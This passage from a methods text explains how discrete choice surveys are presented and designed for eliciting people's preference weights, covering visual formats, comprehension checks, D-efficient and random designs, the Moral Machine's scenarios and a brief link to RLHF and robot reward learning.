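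*The influence of choice task layout* (2013), an early report on 31 of the parents, gives some idea of how much the weights changed. The weight on how long protection lasts was 3.7 times the weight on cost when the features were described in words, and about 1.5 times when they were shown in graphics. More random error in one format would have shrunk both weights by the same proportion, so it can't explain the change in the ratio, but with so few parents, chance might.

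The same report found that 58% of the parents changed at least one of their nine answers between formats, but this is weaker evidence for an effect of format than it seems. When Boerstler and colleagues repeated controversial kidney scenarios unchanged, people changed at least 10% of their answers. At that rate, 61% of respondents would change at least one answer in nine even if the format had no effect.

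If two formats give different weights, at least one set must be wrong, and the researcher can't tell which without knowing the parents' true weights. Veldwijk and colleagues favoured words because the answers were more consistent and the estimates for the levels more valid. Researchers usually test validity here by checking whether plainly better levels, such as longer protection at the same price, get higher scores.

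Both signs are useful, but a bad format can produce both. Suppose the respondent from the kidney example, who gives 0.2 to each life-year and 0.3 to each year waited, sees a graphic that shows life-years so vividly that they stop looking at waiting time. Their answers may become more consistent because they now depend on one feature, and more life-years still score higher than fewer, but the fitted weight on waiting is zero. Conversely, a format that gets people to consider every feature may make them answer less consistently. Consistency is better evidence when people also pass a test of understanding and don't report ignoring features.

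### Icon arrays, charts and the layout of risks

Many of the pictures in health surveys show probabilities. A popular choice is the *icon array*, a grid of small figures, usually 100, in which colour marks the people who suffer the event. (Designers also use colour to highlight differences between options, which is a separate matter.)

The number of figures in an array matters when risks are small. Bradley, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, randomly assigned 858 people in the UK to one of seven formats, including arrays, pie charts, bar charts and words. When asked whether 2 in 100 or 4 in 100 was the bigger risk, 15% of people got it wrong with an array of ten figures, where both risks are less than half of one figure, compared with 2% with an array of 100. Across all the comparisons, however, the 100-figure array scored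 97.5% and the next best format 95.8%. Most participants had been to university and probably found the questions too easy for the results to separate the better formats.

Scalia, Schubbe and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*, dealt with this by recruiting equal numbers of people with high and low scores on a test of understanding numbers and graphs. Their 407 US participants saw the risks of stroke and death after three treatments for a blocked neck artery. With the icon array, 61% answered all three test questions correctly, compared with 59% with the bar graph. The difference was not significant, either overall or among people with low scores. Most participants preferred the bar graph. Neither experiment asked people to make trade-offs, so there were no weights to compare.

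Surveys about treatments often have to show several risks at several points in time, which is harder to lay out than one percentage. *Using Separate Single-Outcome Risk Presentations Instead of Integrated Multioutcome Formats Improves Comprehension* (Wallace, Weissler and colleagues, 2024) tested ways of doing this on 2,242 US adults. Each treatment had four numbers, covering two risks at two points in time. Some people saw a separate display for each risk, and others saw the risks combined. The displays also varied in whether they used icon arrays and whether they ran across or down the page.

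*Risk Communication for Discrete Choice Experiments*, a conference report by Weissler, Wallace and colleagues on the same experiment, gives respondents' scores on 12 test questions. Respondents answered 76.7% to 78.3% of the questions correctly when the risks were displayed separately, and 70.0% with the worst layout, a vertical one with combined icon arrays. After adjusting for other factors, combining the risks lowered scores by 0.63 correct answers out of 12. Icon arrays made little difference on average, since separate displays without them also scored 76.7%. But without the arrays, people who read graphs poorly did worse and people who read them well did better. Even with the best layout, the average respondent got between two and three questions wrong. These scores measure understanding, and a layout that raises them might not change the weights.

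*Visualizing risk* (2025) tested whether the graphics used to show risk affect people's survey choices. Interviews with 13 people first ruled out some formats, including arrays of ten icons and risk ladders. Then 1,669 Dutch people eligible for a flu vaccination saw its risks as an icon array of 100, as columns, or as stacked columns, where one full column shows both those affected and those not. Icon arrays and stacked columns were associated with somewhat better understanding and more reliable answers than plain columns, particularly in some subgroups. But any differences in results between the three graphics were too small to matter clinically. In a second experiment, 630 people saw either icon arrays or stacked columns, and the survey choices of 604 of them could be compared with their real vaccination decisions. The choices predicted those decisions about equally well with either graphic.

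A conference report on that project's earlier stage, also called *Visualizing Risk* (Marceta, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues, 2024), found no statistically significant difference in understanding either, so the advantage over plain columns is probably small. This doesn't contradict the vaccine study of parents, because replacing words with pictures may well change the weights more than replacing one good chart with another.

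### Video and animation

Videos take longer to make than text, so researchers want to know whether they improve the data. Lim, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Are Videos or Text Better for Describing Attributes in Stated-Preference Surveys?*, gave some people a text survey about ovarian cancer treatments and others the same information with four video clips among the text. Of the 95 eligible people who finished, the 41 in the video group answered an average of 9.1 of ten test questions correctly, and the 54 in the text group answered 8.6. The difference is statistically significant but small, because both groups were near the maximum. The preference weights did not differ systematically between the groups, but with so few people, the study could have detected only a large difference.

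One study tested animation in a survey of 300 members of the public about a tool that would help doctors choose a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. In the survey, 158 people read 15 pages of plain text with icon arrays, and 142 watched the same content as an animated story about a stick figure. Both versions explained difficult features, including two kinds of predictive accuracy, the risk of infection and the delay before treatment. The two groups' weights did not differ significantly once the researchers allowed for differences in how random the answers were. The text group's answers were more random, which made its weights about 80% as large overall. If a text reader picks an option 69% of the time, an animation viewer with the same values would pick it about 73% of the time.

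Viewers and readers gave similar ratings of how easy the choices were. The researchers did not measure understanding directly, fearing that a quiz would make people feel examined and leave. One indirect sign favours the animation. Among people who said they had based their choices on only one or two features, 43% of the readers reported ignoring the infection risk, against 19% of the viewers. However, 28 people left during the explanations, 23 of them from the animation group. If the least patient viewers left and the least patient readers stayed, the remaining viewers would look more consistent even if the animation taught them nothing.

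Wright, Vass and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Different Modes of Information Provision on Preferences*, repeated the comparison with 1,000 UK adults, using the newborn blood test for nine serious conditions, and found a smaller effect. The 475 people who watched an animation had weights about 9% larger overall (95% confidence interval 1% to 18%) than the 525 who read the official leaflet. Both groups made nearly the same trade-offs. Viewers would wait about 36 more days for results, and readers about 38, to get a programme whose treatments stop a disease rather than just relieve symptoms. Viewers also rated their information as easier to understand.

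Part of this gain may come from differences in viewing time and content rather than from animation. The median reader spent 52 seconds on the leaflet, while the median viewer spent over six minutes on the video, so a leaflet that people read thoroughly might have done as well. The animation also stated directly that parents could refuse the test, which the leaflet did not.

Wright and colleagues suggest weighing the cost of an animation against the cost of recruiting more people. For close choices, the information in each answer about a trade-off grows with the square of the weights' overall size, so by a rough calculation, a 9% increase in that size is worth about as much as 19% more respondents (1.09² ≈ 1.19). Extra respondents may well be cheaper than an animation for a survey of a few hundred people from an online panel, but in a survey of patients with a rare disease there may be no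 one else to recruit.

### Practice questions and checks of understanding

Before the real questions, many surveys walk people through an example and give them one or two practice choices. *Acceptable risks of treatments* did both, after asking questions about the background material. *A study protocol for quantifying patient preferences in neuromuscular disorders* adds narrated lessons of about five minutes each. For patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis, some of whom had limited literacy, *Defining person-centred treatment support for multidrug-resistant TB* used icons for the levels and an illustrated flipbook that participants reviewed before starting. The column of differences in the heart-transplant survey also helped respondents, who didn't have to do the subtraction themselves.

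Researchers have paid little attention to how such preparation affects the weights, and respondents may not remember an explanation given at the start. In *Exploring how individuals complete the choice tasks in a discrete choice experiment*, 70 people talked through four choices about vaccination or cancer screening. Many could not repeat the definitions of the risks they had just read. Most still preferred the lower risks, so they understood that lower was better, which may be enough to choose sensibly. But 16 of the 70 consistently mentioned fewer than three features when explaining their choices, and people with less education or lower literacy were more likely to do this.

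Asking people whether they understood is quick but unreliable. In data from 1,133 US respondents, reported by Pickard, Nazari and colleagues (2026) in *Preference Elicitation Using TTO and DCE*, only 1.5% said they had trouble understanding pairwise choices between states of health, though 44% said they found it hard to decide. In the layout experiment, 2,242 US adults missed more than a fifth of the comprehension questions. The two surveys had different tasks and samples, but the gap is large. People may not notice a misunderstanding, and *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* points out that they may hide one if they think their payment depends on it. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *Can an Animation Improve Parents' Knowledge*, 78% of parents who watched an animation about genetic testing in pregnancy called it easy to understand, yet about nine in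 ten also found it too technical.

A pilot should include people like the ones who will take the real survey. *The EORTC QLU-C10D discrete choice experiment for cancer patients* asked 48 cancer patients and 192 members of the general public to judge descriptions of health. The descriptions were unclear to 24% of the patients and 7% of the public, so a pilot with only the public would have greatly understated how unclear they were to patients.

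### Low numeracy and the people who fail

Scalia and colleagues cite estimates that about 22% of Americans can solve only one-step arithmetic problems and that a third have difficulty with standard graphs. Surveys of university graduates will miss most of these difficulties. Survey designers also can't simply let each person choose a format, because in Bradley and colleagues' experiment, people who got none or two of the four arithmetic questions right preferred the array of ten figures but compared risks less well with it than with the array of 100.

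Better explanations don't help everyone equally either. Wright and colleagues found that the animation made answers more consistent among people with degrees and less consistent among people with vocational qualifications. Only about 45 people in each group had vocational qualifications, so the result may be due to chance, but it is a reason to check each education group separately.

Researchers often include a test question and may drop anyone who fails it. A common test is a *dominated pair*, in which one option is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that even people who understand everything will sometimes pick the worse option, so a failure doesn't prove confusion. For the respondent in the kidney example, 5 extra life-years with equal waiting times make a score difference of 1.0, so the model predicts that this person will pick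 the worse option 27% of the time. In Wright and colleagues' survey, 17.6% failed such a test, compared with the 30% predicted from the fitted weights.

Excluding people who fail can also bias the average. Suppose 20% of respondents have low numeracy, and 40% of them fail, compared with 10% of the others. After exclusion, the low-numeracy group makes up only 14% of the sample. If that group gives waiting time an average weight of 0.6 and the others give it 0.2, the overall average falls from 0.28 to 0.26. The error grows with the gap between the groups' failure rates and with the gap between their values. Exclusion can make the remaining answers look cleaner, but it removes part of the public whose values the designer wants the allocation system to reflect.

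Keeping everyone also distorts the results, because people who click at random shrink the weights. Researchers can fit the model with and without the people who failed the test to see whether excluding them changes the results. When Wright and colleagues did this, the trade-offs did not change, and the animation's advantage in consistency fell from 9% to 8%. The test can also serve as practice if the researcher explains the right answer and lets respondents try again. Losing people who quit because the survey is too hard causes the same bias as excluding people, and the researcher knows less about those who quit.

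### Direct tests in AI

Almost all of this evidence comes from health surveys, in which people read about an unfamiliar treatment and a handful of features. Researchers know much less about the interfaces that AI developers use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls their design "more of an art than a science" because few researchers have studied how small changes affect users. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared six interfaces with 360 people, but the interfaces differed in how people gave their opinions, such as by rating or ranking, rather than in how the options were explained. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to judge in line with a particular preference model, which is a different aim from helping them understand a feature.

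The closest test is in robotics. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to do a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop and another person. People can't attend to everything at once, so the demonstrator may be careful about the laptop but neglect the distance to the other person. An algorithm detects the neglected features and then presents pairs of movements, from which the demonstrator chooses the better one. Each pair can come with a message that lists the features the algorithm is uncertain about, with a request to focus on them.

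The learner then interprets the answer with a modified Bradley-Terry model, in which the score difference is

$$d = \sum_j \beta_j\,w_j\,(x_{Aj}-x_{Bj}).$$

Here $\beta_j$ is how much the user attends to feature $j$. Without a message, the learner gives every feature the same positive $\beta$, but with one it sets $\beta$ to zero for every feature the message does not mention, as if the user could not see it. Merker and colleagues also changed the learner's starting beliefs so that it relied on the demonstration for the features the user had attended to and stayed uncertain about the neglected ones. In a user study, the messages and the new starting beliefs each significantly improved how well the learner recovered people's rewards, and each worked better with the other.

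This is direct evidence that a sentence of explanation can improve a learned reward model. But the sentence directs attention to a feature without explaining what it means, so this result doesn't show that definitions or pictures would have the same effect.

The method also depends on users following the instructions. Suppose a kidney survey told the respondent to focus on waiting time when choosing between patient A, who would gain 10 more life-years, and patient B, who has waited 4 years longer. A respondent who still counts life-years picks A 69% of the time. The learner treats waiting time as the only factor in this choice, so it solves $-4w_W = 0.8$ and gets a weight of −0.2 per year waited instead of 0.3. The negative weight would imply that this person wants to penalise patients for waiting. Giving both patients the same life-years in that question would remove the risk.

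## Spreading feature values across a fixed set of scenarios

Once respondents can understand the features, the designer has to decide which levels to combine in each question. A bad choice can ruin a survey. In the lopsided kidney survey, the patient with more life-years to gain had always waited less, so no number of answers would have separated the weight on life-years from the weight on waiting time. Some surveys choose each question based on the respondent's earlier answers, but in most, the designer fixes a list of questions, or a rule for drawing them at random, before anyone starts.

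### Every combination, or a balanced part

A *full factorial* design contains every possible combination of levels and is rarely practical. *Preferences for Mobile App Features*, a survey about apps for people with heart disease, had only four features with three levels each, but these make 81 possible apps and 3,240 pairs. *Heterogeneity in preferences for outcomes of integrated care* had eight such features, which make 6,561 profiles and about 21.5 million pairs.

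Designers therefore often use a *fractional factorial* design, which uses only part of the full list. They usually want level balance, meaning each level of a feature appears equally often, and orthogonality, meaning no two features are correlated. The table shows a small example that keeps four of the eight possible patients.

| Patient | Life-years gained | Years waited | Dependants |
|---|---|---|---|
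| 1 | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

Of the two patients with 20 life-years, one has waited 7 years and the other 3, and every other pair of features is balanced in the same way. Comparisons among these four patients can therefore separate the three weights.

With only these four patients, the learner can give weight to the wrong feature. In this table, a patient has two dependants exactly when life-years and waiting time are both high or both low. A respondent might ignore dependants but think that waiting should count for more when a patient has more to gain. This is an *interaction*, where the weight of one feature depends on the level of another. It raises the scores of patients 1 and 4 relative to the other two, and the learner will attribute this to a positive weight on dependants, because both explanations fit the data equally well.

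Many researchers use fewer scenarios even though this limits what they can learn about how features interact. In *Understanding preferences for HIV care and treatment in Zambia*, five features gave 162 possible clinics and 13,041 pairs, so the researchers used a balanced fraction. As a result, they could not tell whether, for example, a rude provider matters more to patients when visits are long.

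### Drawing levels at random

Political scientists usually draw each feature's level at random, independently of the other features. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) reviewed major political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% of articles using conjoint analysis gave every level of a feature the same chance of appearing. With enough respondents, these draws make the levels appear about equally often and leave the features nearly uncorrelated. Any combination of levels can appear, so researchers can also look for interactions between features afterwards.

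However, many random questions have obvious answers. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data*, calculated how many. Suppose a question compares two options, A and B, each with four features that have three levels, and everyone agrees which levels are better. On a single feature, A is at least as good as B in 6 of the 9 possible combinations. The chance that this holds for all four features is (2/3)⁴, or 19.8%, and the chance that B is at least as good as A on all four is the same. Adding these and subtracting the 1.2% of pairs that are identical, which the sum counts twice, shows that one option is at least as good as the other on every feature in 38.3% of pairs. With only two features, this rises to 77.8%.

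This matters much less when people disagree about which value of a feature is better, as with a candidate's party, because no option is then better for everybody.

### The information matrix

To compare designs, statisticians calculate how precisely each would pin down the weights. Write $x_i$ for the list of differences between the two options in question $i$, and $p_i$ for the chance that the respondent chooses option A. The *information matrix* for pairwise comparisons is

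$$M = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

The outer product $x_i x_i^{\top}$ is a square table of the products of every pair of differences, and it captures which combination of weights the question tests. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ measures how informative the answer is. It is largest, at 0.25, when the respondent is equally likely to choose either option, and falls towards zero as the answer becomes predictable. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, call it the question's intensity. With many answers, the inverse of $M$ gives the approximate variances of the fitted weights.

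Matrices are hard to rank, so designers usually compare them by a single number, the determinant. A larger determinant means a smaller region of weights that fit the answers about equally well.

Take a survey with two features and four questions. A difference of (1, −1) means that option A is one unit higher on the first feature and one unit lower on the second. If both weights are close to zero, every answer is nearly a coin toss and $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. Suppose all four questions have differences of (1, −1). Then

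$$M = 4 \times 0.25 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det M = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

Every answer depends only on the first weight minus the second. Weights of 0.1 and 0 would fit exactly as well as weights of 5.1 and 5, however many people responded. Now replace two of the questions with (1, 1), where A is higher on both features:

$$M = 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det M = 1.$$

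This is the identity matrix. The learner can now estimate both weights, and the errors in the two estimates are independent.

The calculation changes if both weights are 1. The (1, −1) questions are still coin tosses, but the (1, 1) questions are now dominated pairs, because A is better on both features. Their score difference is 2, the respondent picks A 88% of the time, and $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 to about 0.105. The matrix becomes

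$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.29 \\ -0.29 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det M = 0.42,$$

and the survey needs about 69% more answers to estimate each weight as precisely as before.

The best choice of questions can change too. If the designer widened the (1, 1) pairs to (2, 2), each of these questions would provide four times as much information when the weights are near zero. With weights of 1, the score difference would grow to 4, the answer would be nearly certain, and each question would provide a third less information than the original pair.

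The same thing happens when each option has its own score, as the eight patient profiles did in Freedman and colleagues' survey. Kahle and colleagues derive conditions which imply that if three options have equal scores, the designer should ask about all three pairs equally often. But if the scores are 0, 1.5 and 3, the best design compares only neighbours in the ranking, since 95% of answers would favour the top option over the bottom one anyway. The designer has to know the ranking to use this advice.

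### Designs built on a guess

The most informative questions therefore depend on the weights that the survey is supposed to find, so designers supply a guess, called a *prior*, from earlier studies, experts or a small pilot. Software then looks for the questions with the largest determinant under that guess. Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, presents a free survey platform that does this by *coordinate exchange*, which starts with any list of questions, changes one level at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the determinant.

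The result is a *D-efficient* design, where D stands for determinant. Such designs are now common in health research. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a systematic review, found D-efficient designs in 13 of the 25 choice experiments whose design could be identified, and orthogonal or fractional factorial designs in 7.

A design based on a bad guess about people's weights can be worse than one based on no guess. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *D-efficient or deficient?*, simulated travellers choosing between two ways of making a journey that differed in time and cost. The weights on time and cost together give a value of time, the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour. Walker and colleagues built ten designs and tested them on populations whose true value of time ranged from $0 to $100 an hour. Designs that needed a prior used $20 an hour.

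The D-efficient design was the most precise when the true value was between $10 and $30. Below $5 and above $40 it was the least precise, and above $50 its estimates deteriorated badly. Random and orthogonal designs worked over a much wider range. Some designs spread the prior over a range of values instead of using a single one, and how well they performed depended on the width of that range. Estimating the prior from a small first sample did not make the design as robust as one without any prior. Walker and colleagues conclude that random draws are the easiest method and arguably do as well as any other, and that removing dominated pairs improves them further.

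All the simulated travellers in each population had the same value of time. Surveys about values may be harder to design, because people often disagree about which feature matters more. A design tuned to the average respondent could then give many people questions they find obvious.

With real respondents, the evidence for D-efficient designs is mixed. Walker and colleagues cite an airline survey in which two D-efficient designs gave smaller standard errors than an orthogonal design, but also different weights. *Experimental design issues in choice-based conjoint applied to patient choice in healthcare* describes a randomised trial in patients with schizophrenia that found no overall difference in the weights. *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* describes a survey about treatment for fever in India that used both kinds of design side by side. The calculated D-error,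 which summarises the variance of the fitted weights, was 4.5% lower for the efficient design with priors of zero and 6.3% lower with other priors. An orthogonal design could make up that difference with about 5 to 7% more respondents.

When nobody has a good guess, a random or balanced design is safer. *An information ecology approach to preferences for online medical consultation platforms* used an orthogonal design for this reason. A compromise is to start with a rough prior and revise it. *Heterogeneity in preferences for outcomes of integrated care* took its priors from the literature, updated them after the first 50 respondents in each group, and used a new design for the rest of that group. It also had ten versions of the questionnaire, so that respondents together judged many more combinations than any one of them could.

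### How far apart to set the levels

Wider gaps between levels are more informative until the answer becomes obvious. The kidney respondent gives each life-year a weight of 0.2. The table shows how much information one question gives about that weight when both patients have waited equally long and only the gap in life-years varies. The last column is the squared gap times $p(1-p)$.

| Gap in life-years | Chance of choosing the patient who gains more | Information about the weight |
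|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 88% | 10.5 |
| 12 | 92% | 11.0 |
| 20 | 98% | 7.1 |
| 25 | 99% | 4.2 |

A gap of about 12 years gives the most information, and a gap of 25 gives less than a gap of 5. A wide gap is still useful if another feature partly offsets it. If the patient who would gain 25 fewer life-years has waited 6 years longer, the score difference is 3.2 rather than 5. If the weight on waiting is already known, this question gives more than five times as much information about the weight on life-years as the last row of the table.

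People probably don't follow the Bradley-Terry model when one option is plainly better, though the table also assumes that they do. A respondent who wavers between two close options may hardly ever pick one that is worse in every way. This would explain why fewer people chose the worse option in Wright and colleagues' dominated pair than the fitted weights predicted. The answers to that question alone imply a score difference about 1.8 times as large as the other answers do. If a survey contains many such pairs, fitting one set of weights to all the answers will make the weights too large overall, and could distort their ratios if the pairs involve some features more than others. Bliemer and colleagues found in simulations and in a real survey that dominated pairs can bias the estimates, mainly by changing the overall size of the weights.

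Most analysts delete dominated pairs from the finished design, but this usually destroys its balance and orthogonality. Bliemer and colleagues recommend checking for dominated pairs while searching for a design. They also propose a model that allows choices to be less random when one option is clearly better, which lets researchers keep these pairs.

Researchers who keep dominated pairs to test respondents need a pass mark. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a survey on infographics that used random draws, recommends that future studies exclude anyone who picks the better option in fewer than 80% of these pairs. That threshold seems too strict when the gaps are small. The kidney respondent picks the better option only 73% of the time at a gap of 5 life-years, and so would usually be excluded.

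Levels can also be too extreme to believe. Ride, Goranitis and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for discrete choice experiments in health*, say that the sources for a feature's range help to show that its levels are feasible and mean something to respondents. The range can change the estimated trade-off as well as its precision. Walker and colleagues discuss two studies in which the estimate varied with the range of trade-offs in the questions. One study attributed this to a model that ignored differences between people, while the other concluded that preferences themselves vary with the choices on offer.

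### Curves and interactions

A curved effect would also make the result depend on the range. Suppose that, for one person, going from 0 to 10 life-years adds 3 to a patient's score, and going from 10 to 20 adds only 1. A straight line fitted to a survey with only the levels 0 and 20 would rise by 4 in total, or 0.2 per year. It would predict that this person picks 20 years over 10 in 88% of cases, when the true figure is 73%. Adding a middle level reveals the curve, provided that the model gives each level its own weight, as de la Cuesta and colleagues do. The learner must then estimate more weights, which for the five life-year levels in Boerstler and colleagues' survey would mean four instead of one.

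Before running the software, designers have to decide which curves they want to detect. A search for the largest determinant under a straight-line model tends to favour levels near the ends of the range, which give the widest gaps, and may rarely use the middle levels that would reveal a curve.

Estimating interactions takes more data because there are so many of them. In one survey of voters that de la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed, each political candidate had 13 features with 49 levels in total. That makes 36 weights, one for each level except a baseline level for each feature. Allowing every pair of features to interact adds another 583. Mathematicians have worked out which pairs of options are best for estimating interactions, as in *Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes* (2018), but they assume that all the weights are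 zero to simplify the problem. In a values survey, a more realistic approach is to pick a few interactions that people mention in interviews and make sure the design can detect those. Ride and colleagues' checklist includes reporting which effects the design can identify, so that readers can tell an absent interaction from one the survey could not have detected.

### How the Moral Machine built its scenarios

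*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used restricted random draws on a very large scale. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups should die. Each session had 13 scenarios, two for each of six features (humans or pets, number of lives, age, sex, fitness and social status) and one that was completely random.

The website had 20 characters, including a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, a criminal and a cat. To build an age scenario, the program picked a number from one to five and drew that many pairs, each with a younger and an older character of the same sex. The younger characters went on one side and the older ones on the other. For a scenario about the number of lives, the program put identical groups on both sides and then added characters to one side.

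The program then varied three more features in every scenario: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the groups were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. In all, there were about 26 million possible scenarios, not counting the completely random ones.

Some combinations would have made no sense. Passengers can't cross on a red light, so Awad and colleagues never attached a traffic signal to them. Leaving out a combination creates a correlation, in this case between being a pedestrian and having a signal. If pedestrians on a red light are less likely to be spared, comparing all pedestrians with all passengers would make respondents seem less concerned about pedestrians than they are. Awad and colleagues therefore compared the two groups only in scenarios without signals, and compared legal with illegal crossing only among pedestrians.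 The same approach would work in a kidney survey that left out 90-year-old patients who would gain 25 years of life.

"The Moral Machine Experiment" reported an average effect for each feature, which is the difference between how often people spared characters with one value of the feature and how often they spared characters with the other. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than elderly ones, while characters were only 6 points more likely to be spared when the car could save them by staying on course rather than swerving. Scenarios with crossing signals were less common than those without, so the analysis gave extra weight to the rarer kinds.

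The sizes of these effects depend on how the scenarios pair characters. Age scenarios always put younger characters against older ones. People spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group 25.5%, an effect of 49 points. If half of the age scenarios had instead put young against young or old against old, each group in those scenarios would have been spared half of the time on average. The overall rates would then have been about 62% and 38%, halving the effect to 24.5 points. Awad and colleagues expect that including such scenarios would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species but leave the effect of the number of lives unchanged. A ranking of the features by effect size therefore partly reflects the pairing rules.

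In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) object more broadly that people seem to want cars to treat lives unequally only because of this kind of forced dilemma. They support this with several studies that used a revised format.

### Averages that depend on the mix

Political scientists call figures like these *average marginal component effects*. Each is the change in the chance of choosing an option when one feature changes, averaged over the other features in the survey. They are easy to calculate and don't rely on the Bradley-Terry model, but they are not weights. Suppose we add four years to patient B's wait, which raises B's score for the kidney respondent by 1.2. If the patients were tied, B's chance of being chosen rises from 50% to 77%. If B already led by 3, it rises from 95% to 98.5%. The weight is the same in both cases, but the average effect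 will be larger in a survey with more close pairs.

Interactions can reverse an average effect. In a hypothetical election, being female changes a candidate's chance of winning by +6 points among pro-choice Democrats, −2 among pro-life Democrats, 0 among pro-choice Republicans and −4 among pro-life Republicans. A survey that shows all four types of candidate equally often would give an average effect of zero. But if 95% of real Democratic candidates are pro-choice and 95% of real Republican candidates are pro-life, the average effect is +5.6 points for Democrats and −3.8 for Republicans.

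De la Cuesta and colleagues found a similar pattern in the survey with 13 features, where 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of candidates. Uniform draws had made two thirds of the Republican candidates pro-choice or neutral on abortion, whereas only 3 of 296 actual Republican legislators were. With this mix, being female lowered a congressional candidate's chances by only 0.09 points. They then fitted a model with interactions to the answers and used it to simulate surveys whose candidates resembled real members of Congress. The effect became +5.69 points with the Democratic mix and −1.98 with the Republican one. Party itself accounted for less than a fifth of the shift for Democrats, and the rest came from many small interactions. For presidential candidates, the effect was about −2.4 points and hardly depended on the mix, because sex interacted little with other features.

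Value models have the same problem when they leave out an interaction that matters. If someone cares about waiting time mainly for patients with a lot to gain, a weighted sum fitted to their answers will give waiting time a large weight when the survey includes many such patients and a small weight when it includes few. If the weighted sum is the right model, the mix of patients affects only how precisely the weights are estimated.

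De la Cuesta and colleagues propose drawing the profiles from the population that the results should apply to. Ideally, the researcher knows how often each full combination of features occurs. If only the frequency of each level is available, drawing the features independently at those frequencies still gives the right average, unless three or more features interact. A researcher who cares about one feature can draw it uniformly and take the others from the population, which is usually more precise. Researchers can also run a uniform survey and reweight the results afterwards, but this makes the estimates less precise. For Republican candidates of both kinds, the confidence interval was about three times as wide with reweighting as in the simulated surveys with realistic profiles, which is roughly equivalent to losing nine tenths of the respondents.

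The waiting list is the obvious source of profiles for a kidney allocation system, but real features are often correlated, so drawing from it repeats the lopsided survey's problem in a milder form. If the differences in life-years and waiting time had a correlation of −0.9, the variance of each estimated weight would be about five times as large as with uncorrelated features. Drawing from real patients also produces few of the unusual cases in which a system might go badly wrong. A designer could take most questions from the waiting list, add some with uncorrelated features to separate the weights, and check whether both sets give similar answers.

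A realistic mix doesn't guarantee realistic choices either. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) argues from theory and data that surveys which vary many features at once can exaggerate effects and sometimes reverse them, though it finds that some features have stable effects. For some systems, such as a general-purpose chatbot, nobody can list the cases in advance. For surveys without a natural target population, De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend recalculating the effects under several plausible mixes to see which conclusions hold.

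## How many features should differ between two options

Software that looks for the most informative questions tends to make the two options differ on nearly every feature, because each answer then gives information about nearly every feature's weight. This assumes that people answer as consistently when six features differ as when two do, which is probably wrong. In *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments*, a review of earlier experiments, Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues (2016) report that the number of features almost always affects choices, and that some people use only a few of the features when there are many. In one experiment they cite, the number of features affected random error more than any other aspect of the design.

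A designer can make the questions easier without dropping any features by giving both options the same level on some of them, which health economists call *overlap*. If both kidney patients have waited five years and have two dependants, the respondent can skip those rows.

### What overlap costs

In the two-feature example from the previous section, two questions had differences of (1, −1) and two had (1, 1). With weights near zero, the information matrix had ones on the diagonal. Now let two questions vary only the first feature and two vary only the second:

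$$M = 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The learner gets half as much information about each weight, because only two of the four answers depend on it.

Easier questions can make up for this by raising choice consistency, which enlarges all the weights in proportion. Suppose overlap multiplies every weight $w$ by $k$. The standard error of a weight is one over the square root of the information about it, so it is 1 in the balanced design and √2 with overlap. To estimate trade-offs, we need the error to be small relative to the weight itself. Overlap therefore wins when

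$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{k\,w} < \frac{1}{w}, \qquad \text{that is, when } k > \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41.$$

If $v$ out of $f$ features differ in each question and the gaps stay the same size, the answers provide $v/f$ as much information about each weight as they would if all $f$ features differed. To make up for this, people have to be at least $\sqrt{f/v}$ times as consistent, or 41% more consistent when half the features differ. This is only a rough guide when the weights are large, because the answers then become predictable.

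The example also takes overlap too far. If only one feature differs and everyone agrees which level is better, every question is a dominated pair. A respondent who never made mistakes would pick the better option all four times, and those answers would reveal nothing about how the two features trade off. The learner can estimate the weights only because people make more mistakes when a gap matters less to them. A survey about trade-offs should let at least two features differ, so that they can favor different options.

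### The trial with 3,320 people

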